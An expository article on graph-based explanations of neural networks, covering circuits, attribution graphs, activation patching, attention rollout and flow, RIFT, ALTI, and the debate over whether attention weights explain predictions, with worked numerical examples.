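# Graph-based explanations of neural networks: nodes, edges, benchmarks and baselines

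## What does it mean to explain a network's output with a graph?

A graph-based explanation of a neural network is a map of how the network arrived at one of its outputs. Its nodes stand for parts of the computation, and its directed edges carry weights that express how strongly one part influenced another. If a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the graph might run from the word "Colosseum" through a few dozen internal components to the score for "Rome". Researchers build such graphs to find out which components mattered for an output, and by what route. (Explaining graph neural networks, which take graphs as their input data, is a different subject.)

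A network is already a kind of graph, since each operation feeds later ones. But that graph can have millions of connections, and any one of them may carry nothing important on a given input. So an explanation method has to group operations into nodes, score each edge and discard most of the edges. There are many ways to do this, and they can produce quite different graphs for the same model and input.

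### Origins in image models

The name "attribution graph" comes from work on image classifiers. In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) drew one graph for each class of image that the network InceptionV1 can recognize. The nodes were the network's channels, each of which records how strongly one learned visual pattern appears at each place in the image. They scored each connection by the maximum, over the image, of what one channel contributed to a channel in the next layer. For each image, they then found the five strongest contributors to every channel. An edge's weight was the number of images in the class for which the earlier channel was among the later channel's top five. Finally, they ran Personalized PageRank, an algorithm that ranks a graph's nodes by their connections, and kept the top-ranked channels in each layer. The graph for the tench, a fish, contained a channel for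 hands holding fish, presumably because anglers photograph their catch. The edge weights count how often connections were strong, so they don't show what the classifier would have done without the hands.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the same classifier and gave the field its other central term, "circuit". It defines a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are neurons (or weighted combinations of neurons) and whose edges are the network's own weights between adjacent layers. In one example, a car-detecting neuron receives excitation from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part. Since training fixes the weights, a circuit in this sense is the same for every image.

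Olah and colleagues also found that some neurons respond to several different things, a problem that has shaped the choice of nodes ever since. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic and pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

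The meanings of both words have since changed. "Circuit" now usually means the subset of a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on some task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws attribution graphs for language models. Each graph covers a single prompt, and its nodes are features, which are learned directions in the model's activity that are active on few inputs and often have a recognizable meaning. The definition of an edge also had to change, because a layer in a language model can pass information directly to any later layer, so the weights between neighbouring layers describe only some of the connections.

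### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of this later work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

From there on, each token position carries a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it. The stream is just the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, so what layer 3 adds is still there for layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) counts this change of view, from a stack of layers to a shared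 stream, as a major breakthrough in circuit research.

Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which are the only components that move information from one position to another. At each position i, a head assigns a weight A(i, j) to every position j up to and including i. These attention weights are never negative and add up to 1. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the head then adds to the stream at position i the vector

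Σⱼ A(i, j) · W x(j),

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j and W is a matrix that training has fixed. The formula separates two things a head does. The attention weights settle which positions it reads, and W settles what it takes from them and moves. A head can attend heavily to a token and move almost nothing from it.

The second part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function. The simplest is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The results are the activations of the layer's neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream.

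After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the final vector is a sum and the matrix is linear, the logit for "Rome" is also a sum, with one term for every head, one for every MLP and one for the original token vector. (Models also rescale the vector before applying the matrix, so the sum is exact only if we treat the scale found on that run as a constant.) Ferrando and colleagues describe this decomposition as direct logit attribution. It is about the cleanest accounting anyone has for a transformer, but it covers only each component's direct effect on the logits. It leaves out the effect a head has by changing what a later head attends to, and tracing that kind of influence requires edges between the components.

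### Nodes, edge weights, scope and pruning

Every method requires choosing what a node is, what an edge's weight measures, whether the graph covers one prompt or a whole task, and how to prune the graph.

The size of the graph depends on what counts as a node. In a token graph, a node is a token at a given layer. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) counts 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges in such a graph for an input of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Much of the literature on circuits instead treats each attention head and each MLP as one node, regardless of position. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives 10,296 possible edges under this scheme for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that researchers often use because it takes little compute to run. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*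 (2025) separates the positions and a head's several inputs, and counts about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small on short sentences and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) uses individual MLP neurons as nodes and ranks between 229,376 and 350,208 of them, depending on the model.

A graph with coarse nodes is easy to read, but it is hard to say what each node does. Ameisen and colleagues argue that a head or an MLP plays many unrelated roles across different texts, so finding it in a graph explains rather little. They add that neurons are often polysemantic. They therefore use features as nodes, which they obtain by training transcoders, wide networks with few active units, to imitate the model's MLPs. The resulting graph describes a substitute for part of the model, so someone has to check that the substitute works the way the original does.

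The weight on an edge can measure several things. The easiest to obtain is the attention weight A(i, j), which the model already computes. Some methods, such as attention rollout, combine these weights across layers. But an attention weight doesn't reflect the size of the vector the head moved, and Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers have generally found raw attention weights to be unfaithful explanations.

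A second option is to give each edge its share of a sum. In the graph of Kervadec and colleagues, the vector at each node is exactly the sum of the vectors that arrive along its incoming edges. They divide the size of each incoming vector (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) by the sum of the sizes of all the vectors arriving at that node. This is crude, because two large vectors that cancel each other out both receive a large share. Still, none of the alternatives they tried, including the similarity between the edge's vector and the node's, gave better reconstructions of the model's output.

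A third option multiplies the source's activation by a gradient, the rate at which the target changes when the source changes slightly. Along a linear path, the gradient is a weight. Ameisen and colleagues make the paths between their features linear by holding the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values they took on the prompt. An edge from feature s to feature t then has weight a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the total weight of all the linear paths from s to t.

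One can also intervene by changing the source, running the model again and recording what happens. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field into methods that observe the model and methods that intervene on it. It places gradients under observation, which fairly describes the procedure, but the border is blurry. As *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) explains, edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what an intervention on each edge would do. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while the real interventions would need a run for every edge.

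The next choice is whether the graph should explain one prompt or a whole task. A graph for one prompt can be specific about that prompt but doesn't guarantee anything about other prompts. To build a graph for a task, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* takes the top-ranked nodes for each prompt and keeps those that appear in at least a chosen fraction of the prompts. Other methods average the edge scores over a dataset. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this rests on the unstated hypothesis that a single mechanism performs the task. If a model added small numbers from memory and large ones digit by digit, a single circuit for "addition" would blend the two mechanisms and describe neither. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces a circuit for each prompt and then groups similar circuits into families.

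Finally, methods differ in how they prune the graph. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) works backwards from the output and follows every edge whose importance exceeds a threshold. Kervadec and colleagues also start at the output, but they repeatedly add the most important available edge until they reach a fixed budget. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, circuit work usually keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves a target share of the model's behaviour, generally at least 80%. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and lose 20% of the behaviour explained, which still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

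Kervadec and colleagues studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found mixed evidence that a small set of edges can account for a model's whole output. About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token, and 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability the model spread over its vocabulary. Recovering much more than 60% took roughly ten times as many edges. The size of an explanation therefore depends a good deal on how much of the output it has to explain.

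### Ablation, patching and the second prompt

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with another value to see what the component was doing. The value can be zero, which is simple but arbitrary because zero has no special role in the model, and it may push later layers into states that never otherwise occur. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts, and resampling ablation uses its activation from a run on another prompt.

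The choice of ablation method affects what gets removed. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If all the prompts are English sentences about landmarks, ablating a component doesn't remove what it contributes to recognizing English. The two methods can also give different results. Mean ablation inserts an average activation, whereas resampling, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it, averages the effects of many insertions. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 1), where a is the ablated activation, and a is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half. Inserting the mean, 1, gives an output of 0. Resampling gives 0 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 0.5.

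Activation patching is ablation in which the replacement activations come from a second prompt that the experimenter chooses deliberately. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component, such as the output of one MLP, with its saved value. The experimenter measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeats the patched run for every other component of interest.

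The second prompt, called the counterfactual prompt, determines which components the experiment can detect. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates components that handle the landmark, switching to the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that represent the language, and replacing "the city of" with "the country of" locates those that select which fact to recall. A component that treats both prompts alike scores zero, even if it is essential. A weight obtained by patching is therefore specific to a pair of prompts and is incomplete when reported without them.

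The direction of patching also matters. The procedure above puts counterfactual activations into the original run to see what breaks, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. Denoising puts original activations into the counterfactual run to see what comes back. One can also patch an edge without patching the node it starts from. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), patching a node changes the value that every later component receives from it, while patching an edge changes the value for only one receiver. Patching all of a node's outgoing edges at once is the same as patching the node.

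### Why edge weights are hard to define

With interventions available, it might seem that the right weight for an edge is simply what happens on removing it. For a linear computation this works perfectly. Let y = 2a + b, with a = b = 1, so that y = 3. The input a supplies 2 and b supplies 1. Setting a to zero lowers y by 2, setting b to zero lowers it by 1, and the two effects add up to the whole output. Activation times gradient gives the same numbers. (Even here the weights depend on the replacement value: set a to an average of 0.5 instead of zero and its effect falls to 1.)

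Now let y = ReLU(a + b − 1), again with a = b = 1, so that y = 1. Setting either input alone to zero changes y to ReLU(0), which is 0. Each input therefore accounts for all of the output, and the two effects sum to 2 even though y is only 1.

This function behaves like a logical AND in that both inputs have to be present. An OR, such as y = min(1, a + b), needs only one of them. The table shows each measure's result for all three functions at a = b = 1. In cells with two numbers, the first is for a and the second is for b.

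| Function | Activation × gradient | Drop in y when one input is set to 0 | Drop in y when both are set to 0 | Rise in y when one input is restored from 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2a + b | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 3 | 2, 1 |
| y = ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| y = min(1, a + b) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |

Removing inputs one at a time counts the AND twice and misses the OR. Restoring them one at a time does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that noising finds all the parts of an AND and denoising finds all the parts of an OR. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a search method. It also notes that the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's output needs only one edge from each OR, so a search that rewards small, faithful circuits will prune paths the model really has.

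Integrated gradients, a standard technique, makes the contributions add up to the output by averaging the gradient along the straight line from zero to the actual input. For the AND, it gives each input ½, which sums to 1. But it also gives each input ½ for the OR, so the weights no longer distinguish a case where losing one input destroys the output from a case where losing one input changes nothing. Ameisen and colleagues instead use the edges to account for the value that enters the nonlinearity. In the AND example, that value is a + b − 1, and the contributions are 1, 1 and a constant −1. The contributions add up exactly to that value, but they don't give the change in y when both inputs disappear, because the value before the ReLU falls by 2 and y can fall by only 1.

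This matters because some real models are plainly not close to linear in their components. GPT-2 small can complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", relying on a group of attention heads known as name movers. Backup heads take over when the name movers fail, so the arrangement is something like an OR. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) scored each group by patching it alone, and found an effect of 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the name movers. It then repeated the measurement while holding sets of later components at their original values, so that those components could not compensate for the patch. Averaged over many such sets, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

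## How is a token graph read from a single forward pass?

Token graphs avoid the extra runs that interventions require. A transformer computes its attention weights as it processes a prompt, so saving them from one forward pass gives a number for how strongly each token attends to every other token in each layer. The main task is to combine these numbers into one score per input token.

### Attention plus the residual connection

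In the standard graph, node (ℓ, i) is token i after layer ℓ, and layer 0 holds the input tokens. An edge runs from (ℓ − 1, j) to (ℓ, i) wherever token i can attend to token j. In a decoder, which generates text, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, whereas in an encoder such as BERT, which researchers often adapt to classify text, every token can attend to all tokens.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced the usual edge weight. They average a layer's attention weights over its heads, which gives a matrix A, and then account for the residual stream. Attention adds its output to the vectors V that are already there, so the new vectors are roughly V + AV, or (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Dividing by two makes the weights that enter each node add up to 1 again:

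c = (A + I) / 2

This weight leaves out the MLPs and the matrix W that determines what a head moves, and it treats all heads alike. It also gives old and new information a fixed share of one half each. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, object to this equal split because earlier studies of BERT had found that attention changes a token's vector only a little compared with what the residual connection carries forward.

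A small example will help to compare the methods. Take a decoder with three tokens and two layers, and suppose the model reads its answer off token 3 after layer 2. Let both layers have the same attention. Token 1 can attend only to itself, token 2 divides its attention evenly between tokens 1 and 2, and token 3 gives 0.2 to token 1, 0.6 to token 2 and 0.2 to itself. The formula then gives these edge weights:

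| Reading token | from token 1 | from token 2 | from token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Token 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | – |
| Token 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Token 3's attention in the last layer is not enough, because by then the vector at each position is a blend of many tokens. Attention to a position is therefore no longer attention to the word that started there. Abnar and Zuidema showed this with a six-layer encoder that they trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural (after "the key to the cabinets", for example). They blanked out each word in turn, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared the result with the attention weights. The rank correlation (1 when two orderings agree, 0 when they are unrelated) was 0.69 for attention in the first layer and −0.11 in the third.

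Their first remedy, attention rollout, treats each edge weight as the proportion of a node's content that came along that edge. The amount that travels along a route is the product of the weights on it, and a token's score is the sum over all its routes to the answer. In the example, token 1 has three routes:

- through token 1 in the middle layer: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1
- through token 2: 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075
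- through token 3: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

Token 1's score is 0.235. The same sum gives 0.405 for token 2 and 0.36 for token 3. In practice, the routes don't have to be listed one by one. Multiplying the layers' weight matrices, C(L) · … · C(2) · C(1), adds them all up, and the answer's row of the product holds the scores, which always sum to 1. Rollout would be exactly right for a model that only averaged its vectors with these weights.

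Attention flow, the second remedy, treats each attention weight as the capacity of an edge. A flow assigns an amount to each edge so that no edge carries more than its capacity and, at every node between the token and the answer, as much flows out as flows in. A token's score is the largest possible flow between it and the answer. A route can carry only as much as the smallest capacity along it, and routes that share an edge share its capacity. With two layers, routes from the same token have no edges in common, so their amounts add up. Token 1 gets 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.45, token 2 gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and token 3 gets 0.6.

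Rollout ranks token 2 above token 3, while flow ties them. Flow measures how much could pass through if every edge were used to capacity, and it tends to spread high scores over a group of tokens. Abnar and Zuidema concluded that flow was more reliable, although by the last layer of their verb model both methods had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the scores from blanking out tokens. On a smaller version of BERT trained for sentiment, no method correlated well with input gradients. The correlations were 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw attention.

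Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. With d layers and n tokens, the computation grows as d × n² for rollout and d² × n⁴ for flow, so doubling the length of the text multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by up to 16 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, a 2020 paper on a related method, left flow out of its experiments for this reason. The paper also addressed another limitation of rollout and flow, which is that they don't use the model's output and so give the same scores whether one asks why a model chose "positive" or why it didn't choose "negative". Its method combines relevance scores with gradients, which depend on the class, and removes negative contributions as it works through the attention graph.

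### Generalized attention flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, bring gradients into the flow itself. They keep the pipes but offer three choices of capacity, each averaged over the heads:

- the attention weight A
- the gradient of the model's output with respect to A, with negative values set to zero
- the product of the two, again with negative values set to zero

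The gradient versions also need a backward pass, but they give an edge a large capacity only if more attention along it would raise the output under study.

They also solve for all the tokens at once. An artificial source feeds every node in the last layer, an artificial sink drains every input token, and a token's score is the amount that passes through its node. This raises a problem, because several different flows can all be maximal. Suppose a pipe of capacity 1 leads to a junction, from which two pipes of capacity 1 lead to tokens a and b. The largest total is 1, but all of it could go to a, all of it to b, or any mixture. A score read off one such solution depends on which one the software happens to return. (If one solves a separate problem for each token and keeps only the total, as Abnar and Zuidema proposed, the score is unique.)

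To pick out one solution, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty called a log barrier. Instead of maximizing the total flow F alone, they maximize

F + μ · Σ [log f(e) + log(u(e) − f(e))],

where f(e) is the flow on edge e, u(e) is its capacity and μ is a small positive number. The added terms fall towards minus infinity as an edge becomes empty or full, so the best solution keeps every edge somewhere in between. It is also unique. In the junction example, it splits the flow evenly between a and b.

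They then prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, which in game theory divide a payoff fairly among players by averaging what each player adds to every possible group of the others. What this guarantees depends on how one defines the payoff. Here the payoff of a group of tokens is the sum of the flows through them in the one solution already found. A token therefore adds its own flow to every group, so its Shapley value must equal that flow. The theorem doesn't involve running the model without some of its tokens, so it can't show that the scores reflect what the model would do without them.

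The experiments cover text classification with encoders and measure how far the probability of the predicted label falls when the highest-scoring tokens are masked. On IMDb film reviews, the average drop was 0.329 for tokens chosen by raw attention, 0.313 for flow with attention as the capacity, and 0.498 for flow with attention times gradient. Flow with attention alone did no better than raw attention there, so the improvement seems to come from the gradients. Flow with attention times gradient also had the largest drop on three of the other four datasets, but not on Yelp reviews. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht name running time on long inputs as the main limitation, since the optimization problem grows with the number of tokens and is hard to run in parallel.

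### RIFT and the path of least resistance

Rollout and flow both add up many routes. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) instead scores each token by its single best route. It keeps the edge weight c = (A + I)/2 but treats it as an electrical conductance, so an edge has resistance 1/c. A route's resistance is the sum of its edges' resistances. A token's score is 1 divided by the smallest resistance of any route from the token to the answer.

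The number of routes is enormous, but there is no need to search them one by one. Let B(ℓ, j) be the smallest resistance from token j after layer ℓ to the answer at position t after the last layer, L. The algorithm works backwards:

1. Set B(L, t) = 0, and set B(L, i) to infinity for every other token i.
2. For each layer ℓ from L down to 1, and for each token j, set B(ℓ − 1, j) to the smallest value of 1/c(i, j) + B(ℓ, i) over all tokens i ≥ j, where c(i, j) is the weight in layer ℓ with which token i reads token j.
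3. Give each input token s the score 1/B(0, s).

This is dynamic programming, a standard way to find shortest paths. It is exact because every route from a node consists of one edge to the next layer and a route onwards from there, and the algorithm has already computed the best route onwards. One sweep scores every token, in time proportional to L × T² for T tokens. If the program also records which i gave the minimum at each step, it can recover the route.

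In the example, the last layer gives B(1, 1) = 1/0.1 = 10, B(1, 2) = 1/0.3 = 3.33 and B(1, 3) = 1/0.6 = 1.67. A path from token 1 at the input totals 1 + 10 = 11 if it stays at token 1, 4 + 3.33 = 7.33 if it goes through token 2, and 10 + 1.67 = 11.67 if it goes through token 3. The lowest total is 7.33, so token 1 scores 1/7.33 = 0.136. Tokens 2 and 3 score 0.214 and 0.3. RIFT therefore ranks token 3 first, while rollout ranks token 2 first from the same attention weights.

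Adding resistances penalizes a weak edge heavily. A route with weights 0.5 and 0.5 and a route with weights 0.9 and 0.28 have almost equal products, 0.25 and 0.252, so rollout would score them almost the same. Their resistances are 4 and about 4.7, so RIFT ranks the first route higher. The widest-path score is stricter still because it uses only the weakest edge on each route.

The edge lengths also favour routes that rarely change position. Staying on the same token for one layer adds between 1 and 2 to a route's length, because the residual connection guarantees a weight of at least 0.5. Moving to another token adds 2/A, where A is the attention weight, so a weight of 0.1 adds 20. In a deep model, the shortest route therefore tends to stay on the source token, jump once to the answer position and remain there. For such a token, the score mostly reflects how strongly the answer position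 attended to it in some layer. If information reaches the answer in many small portions, the score does not add them up.

### Why rollout and flow favour early tokens

Jin and colleagues designed RIFT to avoid a bias that particularly affects decoders. Suppose again that there are three tokens and two layers, with the answer at token 3, but that every edge now has the same weight of 0.5. Token 1 has three routes to the answer because it can pass through any of the three tokens in the middle layer, while token 2 has two routes and token 3 has one.

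Each route contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to rollout, so the scores are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, from the earliest token to the last. Each route can carry 0.5, so attention flow gives 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Both methods rate the earliest token three times as influential as the last, purely because of its position. Every route has a resistance of 2 + 2 = 4, so RIFT gives all three tokens 0.25.

The general result holds for any number of layers L ≥ 2. If every edge has the same weight c and the answer is at position t, then for a token at position s:

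- the number of routes N is the binomial coefficient "t − s + L − 1 choose L − 1"
- attention rollout is c^L × N
- attention flow is c × (t − s + 1)
- RIFT is c / L

Flow grows linearly with distance from the answer because t − s + 1 routes share no edge. Each moves to a different position between s and t in the first layer, stays there, and moves to t in the last. Rollout grows far faster. In a 28-layer model, the token just before the answer has 28 routes, and a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷. Jin and colleagues had first expected effective resistance, which lets current spread over every route as in a real circuit, to work best. They prove that it has the same bias, since its inverse never falls as the source moves away from the answer.

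Equal edge weights are a simplification. In real attention, the weights entering a node add up to 1, so a token with many predecessors has its attention split among them. The table compares the other two cases with one in which each token's attention is split evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, using the usual formula. Scores are listed in order for tokens 1, 2 and 3.

| Method | Worked example | Every edge 0.5 | Even attention |
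|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.235, 0.405, 0.360 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.319, 0.236, 0.444 |
| Attention flow | 0.45, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.333, 0.667 |
| RIFT | 0.136, 0.214, 0.300 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.143, 0.136, 0.333 |

With even attention, the last token scores highest because the residual connection keeps half of its content in place at every layer. Rollout and flow rank token 1 well above token 2, even though token 3 attends to both equally. RIFT nearly closes this gap, but token 1 still scores slightly higher because it has no earlier tokens to attend to and so retains all of its own content.

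More layers make the problem worse for flow. All flow to the answer passes through the edges of the last layer. A token at position s can use only the edges that come from position s or later, so the first token in the prompt can use all of them. Once there are enough layers for an early token to reach every position, these last edges can become the only limit, and flow then mostly just ranks the tokens from first to last.

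Abnar and Zuidema tested their two methods only on encoders, where no mask hides later tokens. They warned that in a decoder both methods would favour early tokens unless one first normalized for how many tokens each position can attend to. Jin and colleagues found that RIFT predicted the effect of replacing a word better than either method did, but they compared it with the original, unnormalized versions. It remains open how much of the gap a good normalization would close.

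### Edges that measure contribution

All these graphs start from attention weights, which don't reflect the size of the vector A(i, j) · W x(j) that a head moves from token j. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring the length of that whole vector.

Earlier work had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. But Kobayashi and colleagues analysed 992 Wikipedia passages and found that the vectors arriving from separators were small. Heads that gave the separator more attention tended to receive a shorter vector from it, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. A plausible reason is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is useful to it, and attending to the separator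 has little effect on its output. A graph of attention weights would therefore show thick edges from the separator even though it contributes almost nothing.

Frequent words, such as "the", also had shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity), but their attention weights showed no such pattern. BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words by shrinking the vectors it moves from them.

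But length ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other out still look important. It is also sensitive to a known quirk of these models, in which a few coordinates take very large values and dominate any measure that squares them. Ferrando and colleagues therefore designed ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which asks how close each incoming vector is to the total. They measure closeness with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If z is one of the vectors that add up to y, its proximity is

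proximity(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁),

and its share is its proximity divided by the sum of all the proximities.

Suppose the vectors (3, 0) and (1, 1) arrive at a node. Their sum is (4, 1), which has L1 norm 5. The first vector's distance from the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so its proximity is 5 − 2 = 3. The second vector's distance is 3 + 0 = 3, so its proximity is 5 − 3 = 2. Their shares are 3/5 = 0.6 and 2/5 = 0.4.

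The measure behaves oddly when vectors cancel. Suppose (5, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 1) arrive, with sum (1, 1) and norm 2. The first vector is at distance 5 from the sum and the second at distance 6, so both have a proximity of zero and the third gets the entire share. These shares are reasonable as a description of which vector the result resembles, but they are a poor guide to what an intervention would do, because removing (5, 0) would change the result more than removing either of the others.

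In ALTI, the vector that arrives from a token combines what all the heads moved, and a token's own vector also includes what the residual connection carried, so the balance between attention and residual is measured instead of fixed at one half. The shares fill a matrix for each layer, and multiplying the matrices gives a score for each input token, as in rollout. Ferrando and colleagues also ran this multiplication with vector lengths in place of proximities, using Euclidean distance for both to keep the comparison fair. On a set of short film reviews with BERT, deleting the top-ranked tokens lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.30 on average for proximity and 0.13 for length. The choice of edge therefore matters a good deal even when edges are combined the same way. ALTI leaves out the MLPs and the classifier on top of the transformer, so, like rollout, it can't give separate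 explanations for different classes.

*Information Flow Routes* uses ALTI's proximity formula to build a subgraph instead of a table of scores. It gives each token two nodes per layer, one after attention and one after the MLP. Every node is then an exact sum of incoming vectors, and each head's contribution from each token is a separate term. The algorithm works backwards from the last token's final node and keeps every edge whose share exceeds a threshold τ, which was 0.04 in one graph for GPT-2 small.

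The threshold applies to each node separately. An edge that supplies 60% of a node passes easily, even if that node supplies only 5% of the next one. Rollout would multiply the two shares and get 3%. A thick edge near the bottom of the graph therefore contributes a lot to the node it feeds but may matter much less to the prediction. MLPs also tend to receive larger shares than heads, because the method splits attention into its heads but treats each MLP as a whole.

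In return, the method is fast and broadly applicable. On the task of completing sentences about John and Mary, it took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search that uses patching. It also needs no counterfactual prompt, so it works on ordinary text. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the heads that mattered most in their layers included some that read the previous token and some that join the pieces of a split word. Some heads that were unimportant on general web text became important for computer code or addition.

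Without a counterfactual prompt, the graph also mixes general-purpose components with those specific to the task. For the John and Mary sentences, the routes contained most of the heads that patching had identified, plus several that were active on every prompt. Those extra heads disappeared when *Information Flow Routes* compared the routes with those for sentences naming three different people. The method also provides no direct evidence of cause, because it never changes an activation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, classes it as non-causal and reports that it generally did worse than methods that estimate the effects of patching.

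### Does attention explain a prediction?

The dispute over whether attention weights explain anything is older than these refinements and began with a simpler kind of model. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and update a hidden vector at each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden vectors, and a classifier turns that average into a prediction. People commonly highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reason for the output.

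Jain and Wallace argued that if attention is a faithful explanation, it should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients or the effect of leaving a word out. They also argued that different attention should have led to a different prediction.

The attention weights did poorly on both tests. The rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 on IMDb reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. The second test was to shuffle the weights at random, and also to search for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged. Such weights usually existed. In one negative review, the model attended to the word "waste", but an alternative set of weights put the attention on "was" and produced the same output. There were exceptions, notably patients' records that the model classed as showing diabetes.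 Those predictions depend on a few words, and moving the attention away from them did change the prediction.

They suspected the recurrent network was the cause, since the hidden vector at each word can contain information from every other word. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, attention agreed with gradients much better (0.65 on IMDb). The same mixing of information across words led Abnar and Zuidema to trace attention back through the layers of a transformer.

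Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They pointed out that a trained part of the model computes the attention weights, and the rest of the model learned to work with that part. Overwriting the weights by hand, separately for each text, shows that the classifier can reach the same output with different weights, but not that any trained model would produce those weights. Reviews average 179 words and the weights only have to reproduce a single number, so it would be surprising if no alternative existed. They also held that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

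They backed this up with experiments. First, they forced the attention to be uniform. On two news-classification tasks the models did almost as well as before (on one, the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.960 compared with 0.964), so results on those tasks aren't evidence about attention either way. Next, they trained an entire model to imitate the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked, though the attention differed less than it had when Jain and Wallace changed the weights text by text.

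The final experiment used attention weights from various models in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb, this network scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.905 with weights from the original recurrent model, but only 0.700 with weights from the imitator. The original weights evidently carried information about which words matter that the imitator's weights lacked. The exception among the four datasets was the one on types of anaemia, where the imitator's weights did as well as the original ones.

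Later papers questioned these tests. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a very different set of weights might be a second valid explanation, not a deceptive one, if nobody knows which explanations are plausible for the dataset. It adds that an imitator has little room to attend differently if it must copy the original's mistakes as well as its successes. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes attempts to train imitators for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but their attention did not diverge from the original's. Attention therefore seems easier to manipulate on some tasks than on others.

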